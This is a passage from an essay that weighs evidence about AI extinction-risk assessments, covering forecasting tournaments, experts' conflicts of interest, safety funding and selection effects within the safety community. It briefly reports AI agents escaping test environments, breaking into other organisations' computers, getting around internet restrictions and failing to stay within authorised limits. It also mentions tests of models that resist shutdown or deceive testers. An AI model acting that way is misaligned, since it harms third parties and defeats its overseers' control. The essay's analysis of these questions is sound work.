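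The comparison with non-experts was faulty. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in 2016 that the published data didn't record who was an expert, and that Armstrong and Sotala had misread another column of their spreadsheet. They agreed. So their study doesn't support the claim that AI experts know no more than amateurs about when AGI will arrive.

Even a correct comparison could not have shown which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. Two groups can also predict similar years even if only one has good reasons. The data included only people who had chosen to publish a date, so it left out anyone who thought the date was unknowable. And the predictions were about when human-level AI would arrive, so they could not have shown who was right about its dangers.

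### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought experts and superforecasters together to estimate threats to humanity. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part. The experts' fields included AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and climate change. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers expected the groups to reach good shared predictions by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill.

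The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. On questions that nobody could score in time, they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. This gives people a reason to take a question about 2100 seriously, but a participant can win by predicting the others' opinions accurately even if those opinions are wrong.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and disease, but the gap was much wider for AI.

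Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between participants' forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect anyone to prove them wrong. As support, the paper reports that people who were strongly worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be.

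The overestimates suggest a poor grasp of what other people think. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet should give a low risk estimate for the next few years and a much higher one for the century.

### Eight weeks between sceptics and the worried

One objection to the tournament was that participants had too little time to understand the arguments about AI, since the AI questions were mixed in with dozens of others. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never heard those arguments. One participant had the opposite problem. He had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent AI advances hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them.

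The Institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, including safety researchers. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

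The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the policy response to AI after GPT-4 drew the attention of governments and the public. Both groups could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

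Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

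They give an example of how one person might respond to a fairly informative question. A sceptic whose risk estimate is 1% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. She will raise her estimate to 3.37% if it happens and lower it to 0.41% if it doesn't. These answers are consistent because 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is about 1%, her starting estimate. The event would more than triple her estimate but still leave it far below 20%.

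Sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theoretical arguments. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like such a demonstration, but escaping from a test environment is easier than what the crux describes. Both groups would find it very informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would be more likely to treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence than to simply follow the crowd.

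The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a halving of the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

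### Near-term accuracy and long-term fears

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Four of the questions concerned AI tests, and these are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
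|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the Olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts get a Brier score of about 0.84 and the superforecasters about 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

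The experts' success in forecasting AI progress is limited evidence that they deserve more trust on extinction, because all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. They are closer to one success than to four. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture than happened, and the experts were further off. One explanation is that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress quickly.

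Across all resolved questions, the two groups had almost identical accuracy. Neither group beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did clearly better than individual forecasters, which is a reason to average a group's answers before looking for its single best member.

The Institute also checked whether the tournament's more accurate participants were more worried about long-run risks. The correlations between short-term accuracy and forecasts of various risks for 2100 were all close to zero. The Institute concludes that near-term accuracy offers little evidence so far about whose long-term views are most credible. It could have missed a modest link, since it used only 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that didn't happen.

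Samotsvety, a forecasting team outside the tournament with a strong record, gives much higher probabilities of AI disaster than the tournament's superforecasters did. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that the team had spent longer on the question and had deeper technical knowledge, but found the forecasts hard to compare because the questions differed.

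### Has AI moved faster or slower than people expected?

The Institute now also surveys a standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to compare their expectations with events as they happen. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Both groups in the tournament made the same error, and it weakens the claim that AI experts routinely exaggerate what their technology will soon do.

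Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly surpasses humans. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project later revised this to "more like 75%".

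At 65%, the takeover of research and what follows would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of through 2027. At 75%, the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. The project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates back further. Adjusting the 65% figure for that slowdown, it estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The figure of 65% combines very different results. The scenario predicted that AI systems would score 85% on a test of software repair by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Progress on the length of coding task that AI can complete was 1.04 times the predicted pace by one reading and 0.66 times by another, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The project chose to average within categories first,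 since 7 of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given 75% in the original grading.

Forecasters can be generous when they grade themselves, though the project published its method and its misses. It also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, but admitted that some had been easy because they were already true when it wrote them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a separate survey, which also had errors in both directions. Respondents predicted 88% on the software test, against an actual 81%, but only about half of AI companies' actual revenue. Progress in 2025 was slower than one of the best-known fast scenarios but faster, on many measures, than the typical expert had expected.

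### Being right about capabilities

Nearly all of these scores concern what AI systems can do and what companies earn from them. *AI 2027* could be right about every benchmark and still be wrong about its lethal ending. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which scores Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, has the same limitation. It marks his claim that American companies would keep a lasting lead through secret algorithms as wrong, AGI by 2027 as open, and an intelligence explosion and superintelligence as pending.

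A record of forecasting benchmarks bears mainly on whether a capable system will exist, which is the first of the four factors multiplied to estimate takeover risk. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%. If they had been certain of it and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would have risen only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

Speed can affect the other factors, though. If AGI arrives in 2030 instead of 2080, there are fifty fewer years for researchers to learn how to control it and for governments to prepare. So a superforecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance should probably raise her estimate of extinction somewhat. The size of the increase depends on her views about the goals of AI systems and the strength of institutions, and her errors about mathematics tests are weak evidence about either.

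Forecasters could build a more relevant record by answering questions more directly related to AGI risk, such as whether AI systems resist shutdown in realistic tests or whether governments act on warnings. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents 75 questions chosen because the answers would change people's estimates of AI risk. Twenty-one AI specialists and three superforecasters helped produce them.

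The persuasion tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have made another large error about the speed of AI, and people will still have to decide how dangerous the new system is.

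## Financial and professional interests of those who assess the risk

Since track records help little in identifying who judges extinction risk well, readers often ask what each expert stands to gain. A conflict of interest exists when other people rely on someone's judgement and that person would gain or lose by reaching a particular conclusion. The gain may be money, a job, a grant, an audience or the satisfaction of having been right. Many people with a conflict of interest judge fairly, but on average such interests distort research, and not only in Goldman's example of cancer drugs. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition science which found that studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely as studies with no industry funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

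A reader who learns that Amodei sells AI can reasonably give his word less weight, because someone with a stake may say the same thing whether or not it is true. Goldman's ratio can be used to measure this effect. Suppose an expert with nothing at stake would warn the public with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. Her warning has a ratio of 4 and should move a novice from even odds to 80%. A founder who profits from alarm might warn with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low, a ratio of 1.5, which should move the novice to 60%. An employee whose shares would fall if she spoke out might warn with probability 0.4 if the risk is high and 0.05 if it is low. Her warning has a ratio of 8 and should move the novice to 89%, but the novice should infer little from her silence, since she would probably keep quiet in either case.

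Amodei's financial interest doesn't mean his arguments are wrong. Russell's calculation about the coffee robot would come out the same if he owned shares in a robot company. But an argument relies partly on testimony when one of its premises depends on the speaker's word. If an executive argues that AI is dangerous because an unreleased model deceived its testers, outsiders can't repeat the test, so his interest is a reason to doubt that premise until someone independent has checked it.

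### Interests on every side

| Group | What they stand to gain or lose | Which way it pushes their assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders who warn | Investment, recruits, influence over new rules; also lawsuits and bans | Towards calling AI powerful and dangerous, but safest in their hands |
| Company leaders who reassure | Sales and freedom from regulation | Towards calling the risk small or remote |
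| Employees with equity | The value of their shares, and their jobs | Towards whatever supports the valuation, and against criticising their employer |
| Safety nonprofits | Grants from donors who worry about AI | Towards a high risk that research like theirs can reduce |
| Academics | Grants, citations, attention, access to company data | Towards low risk where industry pays, and high risk where safety donors do |
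| Critics and popular authors | Sales of books and newsletters, and speaking invitations | Towards a confident position, on either side |

Academics are less neutral than they may look. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that technology companies control the data that scientists need to study their products, and are major funders of those studies. Papers with such funding are cited more, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 2024 proposal on AI policy didn't disclose that five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had company ties. The proposal may still be good, but legislators can take such ties into account only if they know about them.

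Popular authors have a financial interest in sounding certain, because a bold thesis usually sells better than a hedged one. Yudkowsky has a best-seller to promote, and his institute grew with the backing of the billionaire Peter Thiel, as the LPE Project notes. The computer scientist Cal Newport, a critic who tells the industry in *Dear AI Companies* to stop its "doom trolling", also has books to sell.

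### Are extinction warnings marketing?

The marketing hypothesis is that AI companies talk about extinction because it benefits them. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists the possible benefits. Warnings could make a product sound powerful, attract investors, give executives influence over regulation and draw attention away from present problems such as copyright and surveillance.

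Some of the best evidence is about timing. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days later. It also notes that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The company attached conditions, including the agreement of its global peers, so it would not have to slow down unless they agreed.

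The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Investors had probably been negotiating a $30 billion deal for more than 17 days. Anthropic also issues warnings and raises money so often that the two are bound to fall close together sometimes by chance. If a company published a major warning every two months, a funding round on a random date would have a 28% chance of coming within 17 days after a warning. The sequence does suggest that warnings don't scare investors away, so Amodei gives up little by making them.

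Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise in AI investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the worry followed. (One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has an interest too.)

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that warnings of existential risk divert regulators. He contrasts AI companies with American cigarette companies, which decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, flood the debate with possible future harms so that current ones look small. He finds no mention of societal collapse in American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021. But in September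 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, within seconds, praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States.

That sequence shows that the warnings reached politicians, but not why executives gave them. Many of the statement's signatories were academics with no company to protect. The European Union also adopted its AI Act the following year, which imposes duties on present-day uses such as hiring, though Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed to weaken it. Kayser-Bril concedes that executives more likely noticed that the story worked than planned it in secret.

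A strong objection to the hypothesis is that the concern predates the companies. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That June, while co-founding the company, he said AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, so he evidently saw no contradiction between fearing the technology and making a business of it.

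Most technology executives have also played the risk down. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024, found that Elon Musk was the only serving leader of one of the most valuable technology companies who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared the technology to a microwave oven. If talk of extinction helped the whole industry, these executives would have had good reason to warn of it too.

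But companies have different commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone and benefits when people are calm about AI, while a younger company that competes on trustworthiness might benefit when they are alarmed. One reader of the article suggested that executives disagree because their companies have different market strategies. So reassurances from executives like Nvidia's count against an industry-wide conspiracy to exaggerate the risk, but they are little evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI.

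Changes in Altman's and Amodei's tone fit poorly with the hypothesis that their warnings are marketing, because neither man's tone has followed his need for money in any simple way. Obsolete found that both sounded more cheerful as their companies grew, whereas a marketer whose warnings worked would have kept issuing them. By 2026 both were warning again as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public.

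### Warnings as a bid for regulation

Companies can also use regulation against competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", bending rules to suit the firm they are supposed to restrain. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei rejected the charge and that Hoffman, an investor, defended him. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that more regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

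Most large companies haven't behaved as this theory predicts. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Anthropic fits the theory better. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the company gave $20 million to a group that backs political candidates who favour AI safety regulation. That donation could reflect either a sincere fear of AI or a wish to burden rivals.

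A bill's details reveal more than a company's support for it. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would constrain Anthropic and spare start-ups, while requiring every developer to hire lawyers and auditors would favour companies that can afford them. Legislators can judge whether a rule would reduce the risk without knowing why Anthropic wants it.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that people who feared what Google and Meta would do with AI founded OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that market incentives later co-opted both companies. This is a more plausible account of motive than pure marketing. On this view, the founders' fear was real, but they now have a financial reason to believe that the remedy is for their own company to win. Their warnings that AI is dangerous are therefore more credible than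 their claims that they should be the ones to build it.

### What the 2026 pauses show about motive

Pausing work costs a company more than publishing an essay. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had gone two weeks without the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model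 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

These decisions are evidence against the claim that the companies privately consider their systems harmless. A company that was only pretending to fear its systems would have little reason to give up a product launch shortly before selling shares.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that executives fear extinction. The agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and any software company would hesitate to release a product that might do so again, if only for fear of lawsuits, lost customers and angry legislators. The pauses were also partial, and the companies have not published what the pauses cost them. Ordinary business caution would be a much less plausible explanation for a long pause with no recent incident, while competitors kept going. But the lack of such a pause wouldn't prove that executives are insincere. The New Republic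 doubts that someone who expected catastrophe within a year or two would propose remedies as modest as Amodei's. It concedes, though, that companies that tried to stop would lose staff to competitors, see their valuations collapse and face lawsuits from investors.

### Who pays for safety research

Donors can influence risk assessments without asking anyone to lie, because they decide who can afford to study the subject full time. The biggest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI". The article discloses that Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of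 the field a little more credible.

Newer figures are much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. The organisation expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. Transformer's total is lower partly because it covers a shorter period, and it probably counts different grants. The recipients include Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is receiving $68 million over three years. Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about one half, received $160 million.

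Coefficient's share of the field is harder to establish. Coefficient Giving estimated in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies a total of $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, so Coefficient's $168 million would be 22% to 37% of it. The true share was probably higher, since the $168 million doesn't appear to include policy work.

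Governments provide some independent money. In 2023, Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, less than half of what Coefficient committed in August 2026 alone. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that government institutes have also struggled to keep staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

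Agreement among researchers is weaker evidence when their funding comes from only a few sources. If one donor chooses ten research groups partly because they take the risk of extinction seriously, their agreement that the risk is serious adds little evidence beyond the donor's own view. The groups' experiments are less affected, because a sceptic who does not share the donor's outlook can still rerun a test of whether a model deceives people.

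Safety donors may also favour some remedies over others. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer describes some of the ties behind that suspicion: Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient could have had many other reasons to refuse. But if Elmore is right, it favours people who think that AI is very dangerous and that careful companies should keep building it, which is roughly Anthropic's position.

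Coefficient Giving admits that it and Moskovitz's foundation provide "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and asks other donors to "correct our blind spots". It says that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, and that it sometimes matches other donors' gifts to help with this. It also admits that it was too slow to recognise that more capable AI made technical safety work more valuable. Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He argues that philanthropy has a role because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

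Future donations from Anthropic's co-founders and employees may create a sharper conflict of interest, because nonprofits that inspect AI companies are among the likely recipients. Transformer calculates that the seven co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their wealth were worth $37.8 billion when the company was valued at $380 billion. At the $965 billion valuation that Bloomberg Government reported in June, the same stakes would make the pledges worth about $96 billion. Many employees also plan to give.

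Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. After the attack on Hugging Face, its chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers to investigate what the agents had done. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that as donors come to hold their wealth in AI shares, money for such investigations will rise and fall with the value of the companies under investigation. Investigators funded this way would have a reason to go easy on the companies, though a grant from donors worried about AI gives them a reason to find danger.

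AI safety groups differ in whether they accept money from AI companies and their employees. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Several other safety groups, including Yudkowsky's institute, had published no policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

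### Testimony against interest

Testimony against interest is a statement that harms the person who makes it. Courts in many countries admit some second-hand statements of this kind because people seldom say things that harm themselves unless they believe them. This is evidence that the speaker is sincere, but not that the speaker is right, since people have given up fortunes for false beliefs. A warning that harms the speaker deserves extra weight when the harm is real, no reward makes up for it, and the speaker is in a position to know whether the warning is true.

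Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 only partly meets those conditions. He gave up his post to speak freely, but he was 75 and had worked there for a decade. Leaving mostly removed a conflict of interest, which makes him more like the expert with nothing at stake than the employee who risks her shares. He sacrificed more in professional pride when he told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. Scientists rarely say that about the research that made them famous. A cynic could answer that calling the work dangerous also makes it sound important.

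Jacob Coxon paid a clearer financial price. The 27-year-old mathematician resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of gambling with people's lives. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he left two months before his first shares would have become his to keep. Mills contrasts him with other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, and who had presumably worked long enough to keep their stock.

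He still owns shares in OpenAI, however. His warning could have made him richer if talk of extinction drives up the value of AI companies, or poorer if it brings regulation or drives customers away. His attack on OpenAI as irresponsible makes a loss more likely. He also gained a large audience, which he could hardly have expected; Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted 142 million views on X. Fortune (2026) points out that Hinton had no public backlash against AI to build on when he resigned, while Coxon spoke when politicians were ready to listen.

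Coxon made two claims that deserve different weight. The first was that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so he knows how fast capabilities are growing. But he has no special knowledge of whether institutions could stop a dangerous system, and his lost shares don't change that. The second, which he told Mills, was that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He said he was concerned about what the pressure to race would lead to.

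He also claimed that the people building AI sincerely fear it. He wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who choose sensible words for the press express fear in private. He was well placed to know this, at least about the colleagues he talked to. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. An employee at one of the leading AI companies had earlier told Obsolete much the same about the founders' private views.

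The three insiders describe executives who sound more frightened in private than in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their warnings were mainly marketing. These accounts are the best evidence against the cynical form of the hypothesis, although three is a small sample and two of the insiders worked at the same company. Even if the executives' fear is sincere, it may also be good for business, and it may be mistaken.

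The principle also applies to people who play the risk down. Huang sells AI chips, so it is unsurprising that he says AI is no more alarming than a microwave oven. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, went against his company's apparent interest when he signed the extinction statement. Katja Grace set out the arguments against expecting extinction even though her donors worry about AI. A reader looking for the strongest objections to the case for alarm could reasonably start with her account.

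## Selection effects and close-knit communities

Even specialists with nothing to gain may agree mainly because of how they came to be specialists. People choose what to study, and few would spend a career on a danger they didn't believe in. Some critics think this makes experts on AGI risk look more united than informed people really are. Their argument runs:

1. People who find the case for catastrophe convincing are likelier than others to study it.
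2. They then train, fund and cite one another.
3. Outsiders seldom examine their work.
4. So published assessments overstate how far informed people agree that the risk is high.

The argument describes a selection effect, a distortion that arises when something related to the conclusion filters the people or arguments we observe. The argument is about agreement, not about how dangerous AGI is, and all three of its premises could be true of a field that was right about AGI.

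The formula for non-response bias shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose that 80% of the people who publish on AGI risk are alarmed, and that alarmed researchers were ten times as likely as others to take up the subject. Then about 29% of all the researchers who might have taken it up are alarmed. Nobody knows the real multiplier. If most specialists became alarmed by studying the subject, their agreement would be much better evidence than if they were already alarmed when they began.

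Studying AI risk doesn't by itself reliably make people alarmed. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project hardly changed their estimates, though the organisers had picked them for their scepticism. Hinton became alarmed late in a career spent on other questions, so self-selection can't explain every specialist's view.

### Which arguments people find

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with the Samotsvety team, applied the idea of selection effects to arguments as well as people. In a January 2023 essay explaining his unease with very high estimates of the risk, he wrote that a small group of clever people had spent years producing arguments for expecting catastrophe, while nobody had put similar effort into finding arguments against it. He added that people who find an argument compelling have more reason to spread it.

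Suppose there are twenty equally good arguments on each side. People worried about catastrophe find ten of theirs, while sceptics, who work on other things, find two. A fair reader would weigh ten against two and conclude that the case for catastrophe is much stronger, even though the full set of arguments is balanced.

This gives a sceptic some reason to doubt an argument she can't refute. The same reasoning could excuse her from listening to any argument at all, so how much weight it deserves depends on how hard people have looked for replies. They have looked harder than they once did. Chip makers and AI companies have commercial reasons to want good replies, and LeCun, Thorstad and Grace have all offered some. Some arguments for worry also predate today's AI safety community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, four decades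 before Yudkowsky set up his institute, that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable.

### A thousand readers

An invented example shows how much depends on people whom outsiders never hear from. A thousand people read an argument that AGI will be catastrophic. A hundred of them accept it and go to work in the field. The argument may be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, or it may be unsound. Suppose 12% of readers would accept it if it were sound and 8% would accept it if it were not. (The subject is hard, so most people reject even a good argument and some fall for a bad one.)

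An outsider who meets only the hundred might treat each one as a separate witness. Each acceptance is 0.12/0.08, or 1.5, times as likely if the argument is sound as if it is unsound. If the hundred made up their minds independently, Goldman's ratio for all of them together, by which she should multiply her odds that the argument is sound, would be

(0.12/0.08)^100 ≈ 4 × 10^17.

That is as close to certainty as anyone could want, but it leaves out the other 900. If they all rejected the argument, each rejection counts slightly against it, because 88% of readers would reject a sound argument and 92% an unsound one. The ratio for all thousand readers is

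(0.12/0.08)^100 × (0.88/0.92)^900 ≈ 1.7.

Starting from even odds, the outsider should now be about 63% confident that the argument is sound. She has learned little because a sound argument would persuade about 120 readers and an unsound one about 80, and the actual number was halfway between.

Counting all 900 as rejections is also a mistake. Some of them accepted the argument but chose another career, such as medicine. Others stopped reading after a page, or found the argument plausible and never thought about it again. Small corrections change the ratio a lot. If 20 of the 900 accepted the argument without entering the field, the ratio rises from 1.7 to about 14,000. If instead 20 of the hundred entered for the salary or the company without accepting the argument, the ratio becomes about 1 to 4,700 against.

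In practice, nobody knows how many people have considered the argument and walked away, or how often people accept bad arguments about AGI. So an outsider can't learn much from the number of specialists who believe in the danger, however large it is. She would do better to examine their reasons, or to find out what happened to the people who left.

### How people join the field

Real recruits to AI safety often form their views alongside other people, unlike the hundred readers in the example, who each decided independently. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a research centre at Princeton University, studied this process and published their results in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They contend that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority) have merged into one "AI safety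 epistemic community", a network of people who share values and methods for deciding what counts as knowledge.

Ahmed and her colleagues based their account on four places where the community forms and produces its claims: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group and reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She finds online forums about AI's effect on the future, decides to work on AI risk, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In the evenings she reads papers posted on the same forums. Each step is sensible, and at each one she meets more people who agree with her.

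Close-knit communities could reward agreement without anyone intending it. A foundation that offers a prize for the best essay on AI risk also chooses the judges. A forecaster who asks when AGI will arrive assumes that the question makes sense, and people who think it doesn't probably won't answer. But Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in any depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than those communities or than economics. They also note that the AI safety community stayed strong after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022, ending one of the community's major funds, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a single donor.

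People who build the field describe the same route with approval. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists university groups, career guidance, workshops, shared offices, public communication and grants. A student could go from her first podcast on the subject to a salaried job without leaving this network.

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a team that funds recruitment and training reports that 60% of respondents to a 2023 survey named a programme or organisation it was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named university groups and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Respondents wrote their answers without prompts, which makes the figure more convincing, although a funder has an interest in finding that its grants work. The survey doesn't show that the programmes changed anyone's beliefs. Someone who was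 already worried might join a student group to meet like-minded people, then name it as a major influence on her career.

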